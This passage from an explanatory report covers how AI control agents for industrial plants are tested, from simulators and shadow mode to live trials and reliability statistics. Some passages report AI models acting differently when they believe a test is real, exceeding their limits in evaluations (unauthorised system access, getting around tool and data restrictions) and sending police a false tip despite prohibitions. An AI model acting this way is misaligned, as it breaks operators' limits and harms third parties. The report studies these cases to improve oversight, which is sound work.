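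A model based on physics usually extrapolates better than one fitted only to past readings, because water that enters the tank and does not leave must still be there at 4.4 metres. Engineers can also vary whatever they are unsure of, such as pump flow, valve speed and sensor delay, and run the agent on hundreds of slightly different simulated tanks. An agent that copes with all of them depends less on any one model being right, but this method covers only the uncertainties that someone has thought of.

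### An agent that can restart a live process

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026), a study from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, shows how quickly the need for data can exceed what a rig can supply. Le and Stadler trained an agent to defend a small waterworks against hackers, using two stand-ins for the plant. One was an emulation, a network of software containers that ran real control programs and exchanged real messages. It had three supervisory computers (two operator screens and an engineering workstation), two PLCs, two water tanks and ordinary background traffic. The other was a much faster simulation that represented the whole plant as a set of probabilities.

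The agent cannot see the intruder, but every 30 seconds it receives six counts of data packets: one for the traffic between the parts of the network, one for each supervisory computer's traffic with the business network, and one for each PLC's traffic with the supervisory computers. It then either does nothing or resets one of the three computers, one of the two tank processes, or everything. A reset reboots the machine and changes its address and passwords, which shuts the intruder out but can temporarily interrupt operations.

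To build the simulation, Le and Stadler needed to know which packet counts to expect in each situation. Each computer can be at one of five stages of an attack, each tank is either normal or corrupted, and the attacker's last move has 15 possible values. With the defender's seven options, that makes

5³ × 2² × 15 × 7 = 52,500 combinations

A full model would need data from about 100 million 30-second periods, or roughly a century, assuming 2,000 measurements for each case. The researchers collected 40,000 periods in 14 days. To work with that smaller dataset, they assumed that the packet counts depend only on what the attacker is doing at the time, not on the state of the computers and tanks or the defender's action.

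They then trained three versions of the agent in the simulation. One used only the latest six counts, another used the last four sets of counts, and the third kept 500 running guesses about the state of the network and updated them every period. A training run covered five million periods, nearly five years of plant time, and the strategies settled within about an hour. The emulation runs in real time, so testing one agent there against one type of attacker for 2,000 periods took 17 hours.

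The score was a running total of penalty points. Each period, a corrupted tank added 10 points, and a computer from which the intruder had learned to control the PLCs added 3.5. Resetting a computer added 2 points, and resetting a tank process added 3. Le and Stadler compared their agents with a simple threshold rule and with an idealised agent that could see everything, including the attacker's moves. In the simulation, the agent with running guesses beat the threshold rule against all three types of attacker. It also beat the two simpler agents in both environments and came close to the idealised one. Extra history did not help, and the agent with four sets of counts tended to do worse than the one with a single set.

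The best agent did worse in the emulation than in the simulation. Le and Stadler expected this, because training had fitted the agent to the simulation, which only approximates the emulated network. The emulation also only approximates a real waterworks, and nobody has yet measured the gap between those two. Le and Stadler plan to try the method on an industrial test bed.

The good result also depends on information that a real defender may lack. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that the agent updates its guesses with a model of how the attacker behaves. The attackers in the tests followed the same strategies as those in training, and Le and Stadler did not study how well the agent handles other kinds of attack or other networks. The guesses could be wrong from the start if an intruder behaved differently.

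The fixed penalty for a reset is another weakness of the model. A modelled tank has no water level, only a normal and a corrupted state, and restarting its process always deducts 3 points. The benefit of a restart therefore outweighs the penalty within a single period if the chance of corruption is above 30 per cent. On a real tank, a restart might be harmless with the water at three metres and cause an overflow at 4.4. Le and Stadler say that their work does not yet consider operational safety, so their results show that the agent can contain an intruder, but not whether the plant would withstand the agent's actions.

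### Agents in simulated chemical plants

Language models have recently done well at handling upsets in simulation. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026), a language model supervised the ordinary controllers of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark derived from a real chemical plant. The model could change setpoints, switch on ready-made protective controls, run approved procedures, do nothing, or shut the plant down in an orderly way. A separate program checked each proposal against fixed limits and, for changes of setpoint or configuration, also simulated the next six hours.

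The benchmark has 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 runs. In five scenarios, the right response was to leave the plant alone. In another five, the plant always shut down automatically under its ordinary controls. The last three required a change of product that the ordinary controls could not carry out.

| Controller | Automatic shutdowns in 39 runs | Model cost per run |
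|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controls alone | 15 | – |
| Advanced controls designed by experts | 0 | – |
| Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 0 | $2.32 |
| Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 1 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | $0.07 |

These are low failure rates, and the models had no training for this plant. It is less clear how much the models contributed to them. Alhazmi also tested a fixed table of rules with the same summary of the plant's state, the same menu of actions and the same checks, and it kept the plant within its limits as often as the model did. The model identified the cause of the trouble in all 15 dangerous runs, while the table did so in 2. Better diagnosis may matter in upsets that no table covers, but it did not decide the outcome of any upset in the benchmark.

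Sonnet-5 failed once, at low effort. It misdiagnosed a change in the raw material as a sticking valve and kept correcting setpoints until a vessel filled to its shutdown limit. All its actions had passed the checks. The simulation used for checking models a healthy plant without the current disturbance, so it can approve an action that would be safe in normal operation but is unsafe in the plant's actual state.

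The benchmark also can't show whether a model would shut down the plant when that is the right decision, because the expert-designed controls could rescue the plant in every dangerous scenario and the scoring counted an orderly shutdown as a failure. Alhazmi added no artificial faults to the benchmark's built-in disturbances, so an experiment like the one with the tank's frozen sensor still needs to be done.

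A harder set of faults produced many more failures. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated an acetone plant in 20 scenarios of failed pumps, lost cooling and similar faults, some combined. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. Three small language models, with some form of check on their actions, reduced this to between 5 and 8 (25 to 40 per cent). Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, because in four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, none of the single actions that the researchers evaluated would have saved the plant.

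A fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, stopped the plant 13 times without checks, 7 times when fixed rules screened its actions, and 15 times when a language model screened them. Another kind of check used a digital twin to predict the effect of each action. The twin and the "plant" were the same model, an advantage that no real plant offers. The plant is also hypothetical, so there are no plant records to check the simulator against. Vyas and Mercangöz altered the chemistry so that the reaction could run in liquid at about 63 °C, whereas industry runs it as a gas at much higher temperatures.

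An average success rate can also hide inconsistency in how an agent handles the same situation from one day to the next. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) therefore recommends counting the share of scenarios in which every repeated trial succeeds. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes an assistant for a grid control room that attempted 118 tasks five times each and succeeded in 93.7 per cent of the 590 runs. The assistant succeeded in all five trials on only 81 tasks, or 69 per cent, if each of the 37 failures fell on a different task. The share rises to 91 per cent if the failures clustered as tightly as the published figures for each type of task allow.

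Recent language models recognise tests more often than earlier ones did. This makes results from a test rig a weaker guide to how an agent will behave in the plant, because a model may behave worse when it believes the situation is real. Claude did so in an experiment described in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*.

### Keeping the rig apart from the plant

The opposite error, in which testers mistake a live connection for a simulated one, has caused break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet.

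In October 2026, Anthropic reported a milder but broader set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web tool. All this happened on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

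Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, using a form on a police website. The model had been told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which concerned the murder. Its instructions prohibited entering personal data, creating accounts, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026). The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. The company has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

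None of these cases involved a plant, but a hardware-in-the-loop rig could lead to the same kind of accident. The rig contains the same model of PLC as the plant, often with a copy of the plant's configuration, including its network addresses. If someone leaves a cable or a firewall rule in place, a command meant for the simulated pump can reach the real one. The engineer may be running the overflow scenario at the time, with false sensor readings that make the agent pump harder. A tank could overflow within minutes, so finding the mistake in the logs ten weeks later would be too late to prevent it.

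Telling the agent not to contact the plant is a poor substitute for disconnecting the test rig from it. The rig should have its own network and passwords, and before each series of tests an engineer should try to reach the plant from the agent's position and confirm that the attempt fails. The engineer should use a harmless address set up for this check, because even a simple query can disrupt old control equipment.

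A digital twin needs fresh data from the plant it copies, which makes it harder to isolate from that plant. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no lasting access to the plant. Hardware that passes data in only one direction can enforce this. The same link allows shadow mode, in which the agent works on live readings and a computer records its commands without sending them to the equipment.

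## What can be learned by letting an agent advise before it acts?

An engineer can learn a good deal about an agent before it moves a valve. The plant's data historian usually records the operators' decisions as well as the readings, so the engineer can give the agent old readings and compare its choices with the operators'. In shadow mode, the agent makes choices from live readings, but no one carries them out. In an advisory trial, an operator sees the agent's choices and decides whether to carry them out.

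### Replaying old records

Suppose operators used to run the tank's pump by hand, and the data historian stored the level, the town's demand and the pump speed every five minutes. The simplest replay compares the agent's choice with the operator's at each step. Yokogawa (2022) and the chemical company JSR did this before they let a learned controller run a distillation column that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. They checked whether the controller was stable on past data and what it did at times when problems had occurred.

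After the operator and the agent first disagree, the record no longer shows the conditions the agent would have faced if it had been in control. For example, if the operator set the pump speed to 60 per cent at 2:00 and the agent would have chosen 70, the tank level at 2:05 is the result of running the pump at 60.

Importance sampling is a statistical way round this. It uses the occasions on which the operators happened to do what the agent would have done, and adjusts how much each one counts. Say that at six every evening the operators either fill the tank at once, which they do 20 per cent of the time, or wait. Filling at once costs £10 on average and waiting costs £14, because electricity gets dearer. The operators' average cost is

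0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 14 = £13.20

The agent would fill the tank at once 60 per cent of the time, three times as often as the operators, so each recorded case of filling at once counts three times (0.6 ÷ 0.2). It would wait half as often, so each case of waiting counts half (0.4 ÷ 0.8). The estimate for the agent is

0.2 × 3 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 14 = £11.60

For a record with many decisions, the engineer multiplies the ratios together:

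w = (p₁ ÷ q₁) × (p₂ ÷ q₂) × … × (p_T ÷ q_T)

Here p is the agent's probability of choosing the recorded action at each step, q is the operators' probability of choosing it, and T is the number of steps. With n records whose results are R₁ to R_n, the estimate is

(w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_nR_n) ÷ n

On average this gives the right answer, provided that the engineer knows the operators' probabilities and that the operators sometimes do everything the agent might do. The practical difficulty is the long product. If the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, p is either 1 or 0, and a single disagreement reduces the weight of the whole record to zero. Suppose agent and operator agree on 90 per cent of steps, independently of each other step. The share of 50-step records that match throughout is

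0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5 per cent, so 1,000 records yield about five. At five minutes a step, those 1,000 records are nearly six months of operation, and the estimate rests on about 21 hours of it.

Each surviving record has a weight of about 194, so the estimate depends heavily on how many records happen to survive. There could easily be three or eight instead of five. If every record had cost exactly £100, the estimate would then be £58 or £155. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n removes this error but introduces a small bias, and the estimate becomes the plain average of the survivors. Five records can still easily miss a rare failure. If the agent would have overflowed the tank in one record out of a hundred, there is a 95 per cent chance that none of the five would contain an overflow.

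The number of survivors depends heavily on the rate of agreement and the length of the record:

| Agreement per step | Matches among 1,000 records of 50 steps | Matches among 1,000 records of one day (288 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0 |
| 95% | 77 | 0 |
| 99% | 605 | 55 |
| 99.9% | 951 | 750 |

So the method works best for an agent that hardly differs from the operators, which is also the agent least likely to improve on their decisions. Engineers can use some more of the data by scoring each step separately, because a disagreement at step 40 cannot affect the electricity used at step 10. About 349 of the 1,000 records then count towards the estimate for step 10, but still only five count towards the estimate for step 50.

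The operators' probabilities are also a problem because people don't choose actions with known probabilities. The engineer has to estimate q from how often operators made each choice in similar situations, and can judge similarity only from the recorded readings. If an operator slowed the pump because it was rattling, the historian shows the lower speed but not the reason. The problem is worse with an ordinary automatic controller, which always responds to a given situation in the same way. Every other action has a probability of zero, so the ratio p ÷ q is undefined for those actions. Luo and colleagues had records of this kind for their cooling agent, covering less than a year of operation under a hard-coded program, and many of the settings never changed in that time.

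### Predicting the effect of actions nobody took

Another approach is to train a model on the records and use it to predict what a different action would have done. When Luo and colleagues varied the settings in their first models of this sort and held all other inputs fixed, the predictions often did not change. The settings had hardly varied in the records, so the networks had learned to predict energy use well from the other readings alone. Such predictions give an agent almost no basis for choosing between settings.

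The usual measure of prediction error didn't reveal this, because the error was small on the old records. The team therefore listed a few dozen relationships that any good model should reproduce, such as how energy use changes when a lightly loaded plant goes from two chillers to one. They tested whether the networks' predictions followed these relationships, and the average score became the main criterion for deploying a new model. To raise that score, they cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and sometimes accepted a larger prediction error.

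Even then, the networks did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. The solution was to train them only on data from periods when the agent was in control and had varied the settings itself, although the ordinary program had produced about ten times as much data. This is a problem for anyone hoping to rely entirely on old records, since the most useful data came from letting the agent run the building.

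A more cautious way to use such a model is to estimate only the effects of small changes. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) does this with cooling records from the Frontier supercomputer. For every ten-minute interval, the method estimates what a slightly different water temperature or flow would have saved, and it checks that the altered state stays within the range of the training data. The savings are still predictions. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that researchers rarely connect a prediction's accuracy with the energy saved by using it.

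### A well-run plant leaves poor records

Both approaches need records that contain the situations of interest, and good operators keep those situations rare. A well-run tank might stand above four metres during only four of the 105,120 five-minute steps in a year. If the operators stopped the pump each time, the records show that stopping the pump works, but not what would happen if someone only slowed it or stopped it ten minutes later. Ten more years of equally good operation would add about 40 steps of the same kind.

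A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of safety. An agent could choose wrongly in all four dangerous steps and still agree with the operators 99.996 per cent of the time. The table's assumption that disagreements are independent is also optimistic, because they are likely to cluster in upsets. If they do, more records would match from start to finish than the table suggests, but most of the matching records would contain no upsets.

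### Running alongside the operators

Like a replay, shadow mode includes few emergencies. But it shows whether the agent can work with the plant's real data feed, including late readings, gaps and faulty sensors, and answer in time, which a replay doesn't test.

A period in which the agent only advises can catch faults like those Luo and colleagues had to fix. Some sensors were stuck, some jumped suddenly, and some used different units from the limits engineers had written for them. The agent had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the resulting measurements, and the facility managers had never had to write such rules down exactly before. Some rules contradicted each other, so at times the agent had no permitted action. When the team compared the agent's decisions with the ordinary program's, they also found several cases where the program had sensibly done something the agent's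 limits forbade. Their installation allowed for such a period, because the building ignored the agent's recommendations until an operator flipped a switch.

After a shadow run, an engineer can easily count the commands that were late, malformed or outside the limits without knowing what they would have done to the plant. Disagreements between the agent and the operator are harder to interpret, since either may be right. JSR and Yokogawa asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with the controller's instructions on live data. This is a sensible way to find familiar kinds of mistake, but experienced people may also object to a good idea that is new to them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that one of Google's data-centre operators was amazed that an agent had learned to save energy by using winter weather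 to make colder water than normal. A reviewer reading a shadow log might have marked the same choice as an error.

### Decisions without consequences

A shadow run, however long, never exposes the agent to the results of its own choices. Suppose the agent would pump one cubic metre an hour too much. The PLC is in control and holds the water at three metres, so the log shows a disagreement of about 2 per cent that does not grow. If the agent were in control and did not correct itself, the level would rise by five centimetres an hour and reach the upper switch after 30 hours. The agent might well notice the rising water and slow the pump, but the level never rose during the shadow run, so the log contains no evidence of whether it would.

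An agent can go wrong far more often when it controls the plant than in shadow mode. Suppose it makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps. In shadow mode, the ordinary controls keep the plant normal after each mistake, so 50 steps contain 0.5 mistakes on average. In the worst case, an agent in control would never recover from its first mistake, because every later situation would be unfamiliar. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and adding this up over 50 steps gives an average of about 11 bad steps, more than 20 times as many. An agent that recovers at once would stay near 0.5, yet both agents would produce the same shadow log.

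Language-model agents pose a further difficulty because they usually keep a history of their actions. Suppose the agent commands a pump speed of 40 per cent, and the next reading shows 60 because nobody carried out the command. After an hour, its history is full of commands that had no effect, and it may reasonably conclude that the pump is broken. The air-conditioning agent in *Narrow and Deep* did blame the plant when a setpoint failed to move. Engineers can tell the agent that it is only advising, or delete its history after each step, but either way they are testing it under different conditions from those in which it will work. A simulator that starts from the live readings can show the agent what its commands would have done, to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

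### When the operator may refuse

An advisory trial is more informative than a shadow run because operators carry out some of the agent's advice, which has real consequences. But operators choose which advice to follow, and this can make the agent look safer than it is. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations. The operator accepts 80, and two of those cause trouble, a rate of 2.5 per cent. Of the 20 that the operator rejects, ten would have caused trouble. The agent's real rate is therefore 12 per cent, nearly five times the rate for accepted advice, and this higher rate would apply once the agent took over. If operators get into the habit of accepting everything, the bias shrinks, but they also stop fewer harmful actions.

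The trial should therefore record rejected advice and why it was rejected. To measure the benefit fairly, the plant also has to decide in advance when it will use the agent, so that nobody picks the easy days. In their closed-loop trials, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the agent and the ordinary program for about three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each handover because the previous day's controller was still affecting the building. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand.

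The agent saved more when the weather was cool and demand was low, probably because equipment running near full capacity leaves few choices. A trial confined to cool weeks would therefore have overstated the annual saving. The comparison was stricter than most, because engineers had tuned the ordinary program before the trial began.

Advisory trials are also hard to run when an agent makes frequent decisions. An agent that decides every five minutes produces 288 recommendations a day, and few operators have time to consider each one. CISA and its partners suggest sending an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. That procedure suits a new maintenance schedule or an occasional setpoint change, but it is too slow for running a pump.

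### Google's cooling systems

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced the results of an advisory system developed by Google and its sister company DeepMind. ACHR News (2016) reported that they had tested the system on a live data centre with its recommendations switched on and off. Google said that the system consistently cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent and the overhead in power usage effectiveness (PUE) by 15 per cent. Google later moved from advice to direct control, and gave workload as the reason.

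PUE is a site's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches the computers, and the overhead is the amount above 1. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, cutting the overhead by 15 per cent would lower the PUE to 1.102 and total energy use by 1.6 per cent. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the 40 per cent claim in 2018 because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

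Google's data centre operators told the developers that carrying out the agent's recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether it could achieve similar savings without operators carrying them out. In August 2018, Gamble and Gao reported that the agent was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres. The developers had limited it to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. The agent discarded low-confidence actions, the local control system checked every command against its own limits, and operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time.

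Google reported an improvement of 12 per cent when direct control launched and around 30 per cent nine months later. These figures are not comparable with the 40 per cent of 2016, because they measure the energy needed per unit of cooling and compare it with the sites' own past performance, not with periods when the agent was switched off. Google attributes the growing savings to more training data, but its announcement does not separate this from other changes that may have occurred over the nine months. It also does not include figures for how often the safeguards activated or operators took over.

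### A distillation column in Japan

JSR and Yokogawa went through more stages. Their project took a year and a half, from August 2020 to February 2022, to achieve 35 days of continuous control. They trained the controller on a simulator built from the plant's design information, replayed past data, and then tried it on live data, checking whether the process was stable, the product was within specification, and the operators were satisfied. They connected it to the column only after these steps.

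Hiroaki Kanokogi of Yokogawa told Indian Chemical News that the controller operated only two valves. The column kept its existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and its emergency shut-off devices. The companies also planned how staff would respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

Nobody had to take over during the 35 days, but a test in January and February gave little evidence of how the controller would perform in summer. A longer trial followed that included the summer. By March 2023 the controller had run the column for almost a year, apart from a maintenance shutdown, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. According to Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials, the same model remained usable after modifications to the plant during the shutdown. They also report 40 per cent less steam than under manual control. The baseline, given in a footnote, is the steam previously used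 to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not apply to the whole plant.

The main gap in this evidence is how the controller handles upsets. The companies say they checked on past data what it did "when problems occurred", but they did not publish the results. They also did not report how many serious disturbances occurred during the year of live control. The companies made the comparison with manual operation themselves, and they have not described a schedule of alternating periods like the one Luo and colleagues used.

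### Several agents at a gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a more ambitious installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated agents, trained with the same algorithm as the Japanese controller, run the plant's acid gas removal, in which a liquid containing chemicals called amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Hydrogen sulphide is highly toxic, so a serious mistake here could do more harm than spoiling a few batches of product.

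The engineers again began by training the agents and assessing their reliability on a simulator. They then introduced the agents in three phases, optimising one section after another until the agents controlled the core of the process. The agents work through the plant's existing control system and rely on its safety functions. Yokogawa reports that the plant uses 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and around 5 per cent less power, and that operators intervene much less often.

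These are initial results, released before the detailed evaluation was finished. The announcement omits the trial's length and the baseline, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the saving came from the agents rather than from changes in the gas or the weather. Fewer interventions may mean that the process needs less correction, or that operators have stopped looking for things to correct.

### A controller that learned only from records

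The best-documented case of agents moving from learning on past records to direct control comes from a commercial data centre in China. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained agents for two server rooms without a simulator. They had about 180,000 sets of readings from one room, collected over 20 months, and 140,000 from the other. The existing controllers had produced all this data, so it covered only a narrow range of actions.

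The researchers dealt with this by penalising unfamiliar actions. In simplified form, the agent's training score for each situation is

weight × predicted benefit − (agent's action − recorded action)²

with actions on a scale from 0 to 1. If a fan ran at 60 per cent in the records, choosing 70 per cent costs 0.1² = 0.01 points, and choosing 90 per cent costs 0.3² = 0.09, nine times as much. A larger weight lets the agent depart further from past practice in pursuit of savings. Another term penalises actions for which the learned model of the room gives inconsistent answers when it runs forwards and backwards in time.

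The team tested the agent on the records and checked its outputs while it was disconnected from the equipment, then began live control. The data centre's operator at first let the agent run only four of the 10 or 11 air-cooling units in each room, then six, and finally all of them. As in the waterworks that lets an agent run one pump out of three, the early stages were safer than full control but revealed less. The agents ran for more than 2,000 hours in total during 2024, and the researchers observed no violation of the 25 °C limit in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers.

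Zhan and colleagues report that the energy used by the air-cooling units, relative to that used by the servers, fell by 14 to 21 per cent. In the first room, these units drew about 25 kilowatts and the servers about 550, so the saving there was four or five kilowatts. The 21 per cent figure comes from comparing a single day in November with daytime periods in May, although a separate before-and-after check in November also found a clear drop.

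The agents tended to slow the fans and open the cold-water valves a little wider. This could shift some of the work to the chillers and pumps that supply the water, and the calculation doesn't include their electricity. The researchers found no noticeable change in pump speed or incoming water temperature, which is reassuring, but they give no figure for the chillers' energy use.

The researchers could not try riskier methods in rooms full of a customer's servers, so they built a small test room with 22 servers and a stricter temperature limit of 22 °C. Two of the competing methods saved energy there but exceeded the limit. Without the test room, that failure would have remained unknown or occurred in production.

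Anyone copying this system elsewhere would need to re-examine one precaution. The system sends the equipment the average of the agent's last five outputs to keep the controls smooth. If the agent demands full fan speed, only a fifth of the change takes effect at once, and the rest takes another 20 minutes. A server room can apparently tolerate this delay, but in the overflow scenario with the stuck sensor, the water reaches the upper switch after 12 minutes.

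### Advice from language models

Developers built each of these controllers for a particular process. A language model, by contrast, has general knowledge but no record at the plant, which makes an advisory period attractive. Its written explanations make its advice easier to discuss, but they can also make bad advice more persuasive. CISA and its partners warn that such models can invent plausible but false information, and conclude that the models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

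The evidence from an advisory period can also suddenly become outdated. In Japan, the plant changed while the controller stayed the same, but a language model's supplier may replace the model itself. Months of shadow logs and accepted advice then describe software that is no longer in use.

Despite its limits, replay lets engineers test the new model within hours on situations stored from the shadow period, especially those in which the old model went wrong. They have to present each situation many times because the model's answers vary. If the new model gives a dangerous command in 2 per cent of its answers to one situation, there is a two in three chance that the command won't appear in 20 repetitions, and about a one in twenty chance that it won't appear in 150.

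## How much trouble-free operation would show that an agent is safe?

If a model gives a dangerous command in 2 per cent of its answers, exposing it takes about 150 repetitions (3 divided by 0.02). The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation on a live plant, so a clean record there proves little.

### Three divided by the time

Suppose an agent makes dangerous errors at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it makes none in t hours is e^(−λt). An engineer who has just seen t hours without an error can ask how high the rate could be before such a run becomes a one in twenty fluke:

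e^(−λt) = 0.05, which gives λ = 3.0 / t

If an agent runs for time t without an error, the engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 3/t, because any higher rate would have produced at least one error in more than 95 per cent of runs of that length. For 99 per cent confidence, the limit is 4.6/t. If one error occurs during the run, the 95 per cent limit rises to 4.7/t.

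A flaw that has been in the model since the first day can still have a failure rate. Butler and Finelli (1991), two NASA engineers, explain in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the surroundings supply inputs in an unpredictable order, so a fixed flaw causes failures at unpredictable times. The rate therefore depends on both the agent and the plant it controls.

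The learned controller at the Japanese distillation column first ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover. At 95 per cent confidence, this shows only that takeovers would happen no more than once every 280 hours, or about 12 days, on average. If four years of routine use had also passed without a dangerous error, the same calculation would show only that such errors happen no more than once every 16 months on average.

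### What the safety levels would require

The PFD bands for safety integrity levels apply to functions that act only occasionally. For functions in continuous use, IEC 61508 limits the number of dangerous failures per hour instead. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, work out how much failure-free operation each limit requires. At 95 per cent confidence, and for one plant running all year:

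| Level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Failure-free hours needed | Time at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 to 10 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.1 to 1 | 3 million | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 300 million | 34,000 years |

These limits would matter for the tank's agent if nothing else stood between its mistakes and an overflow.

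For a function that acts on demand, engineers count demands instead of hours. If the function fails with probability p on each demand, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, that chance falls to 5 per cent at n = 298, so about 300 demands without a failure are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 0.01. Showing a PFD below 0.001 takes about 3,000. If the function is needed once a year, 300 demands take 300 years.

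A simulator can produce 300 demands overnight. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is correct and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted. If a simulated tank has the wrong shape, 300 clean runs are only weak evidence that the agent can operate the real one safely.

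### Warnings from the 1990s

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) had set out the problem in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after t hours without a failure. The chance of getting through another s hours, they calculated, is

t / (t + s)

Unless the observer has some other reason for confidence, the chance that an agent will run without trouble for as long again as it already has is only one half. A clean year therefore gives only even odds of a second clean year.

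Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the common faults show up first and the rarer ones take longer to find. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total running time at the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. At the 130th failure, it was 70 times. Littlewood and Strigini also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running.

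Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies being tested at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years.

Most plants need much less than that. Littlewood and Strigini also said in 2011 that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit, although others often cited them for one. The level of safety an owner can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence the owner has the resources to gather. But according to the table, a single site cannot demonstrate even SIL 1.

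### "Proven in use"

IEC 61508 has a route called "proven in use" for software that already has a long record. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case in which a client wants to use an existing operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, more than three times what the table requires.

They argue that the hours alone do not justify the claim. The arithmetic holds only if future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones, not just a similar one. For instance, some software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old setting but occasionally occurs in the new one, operators cannot predict the resulting failures from the software's perfect record.

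This condition is especially hard to meet with a language-model agent. Its input includes the readings, its instructions and often a history of earlier actions, so it may never receive the same input twice. An unusual maintenance note in the plant's log could act much like the hidden combination.

The other condition is that someone noticed every failure. An agent's bad command may leave no trace in the water level because the PLC rejected it or an operator corrected it in time. Counting failures without recording their type is also risky. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either lets a driverless car proceed or intervenes. If the log doesn't distinguish needless interventions from missed dangers, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to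 use it cautiously.

### Adding what engineers already know

The even odds of a second clean year assume complete ignorance of the software, but engineers usually know something about it. Bayesian methods combine such knowledge with the operating record. The assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, then uses the record to give more weight to the rates that fit it best. However, hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few defensible beliefs and assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with them.

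Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, use a single belief, the probability P that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If it does have some, let x be its chance of getting through a year without a failure. After one clean year, the chance of another is

(P + (1 − P)x²) / (P + (1 − P)x)

The assessor doesn't know x, so they assume the value that gives the lowest chance of another clean year. That value is in the middle of the range, because a very faulty program would probably have failed already and a slightly faulty one will probably survive another year. For P = 0.5, the worst value is x = 0.41, which gives a guaranteed chance of 83 per cent. For P = 0.9, the guaranteed chance is 97 per cent. The guarantee is weaker over longer periods. With P = 0.5 and one clean year, the guaranteed chance of ten more is about 60 per cent, and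 it approaches 50 per cent as the period grows.

This is a real improvement on even odds, and it addresses what a plant owner wants to know, whether the next year will go well. It suits a short program that engineers can check line by line. It is much less useful for a neural network, because nobody has good grounds for believing that one is free of dangerous faults, and with P = 0 the formula gives no guarantee.

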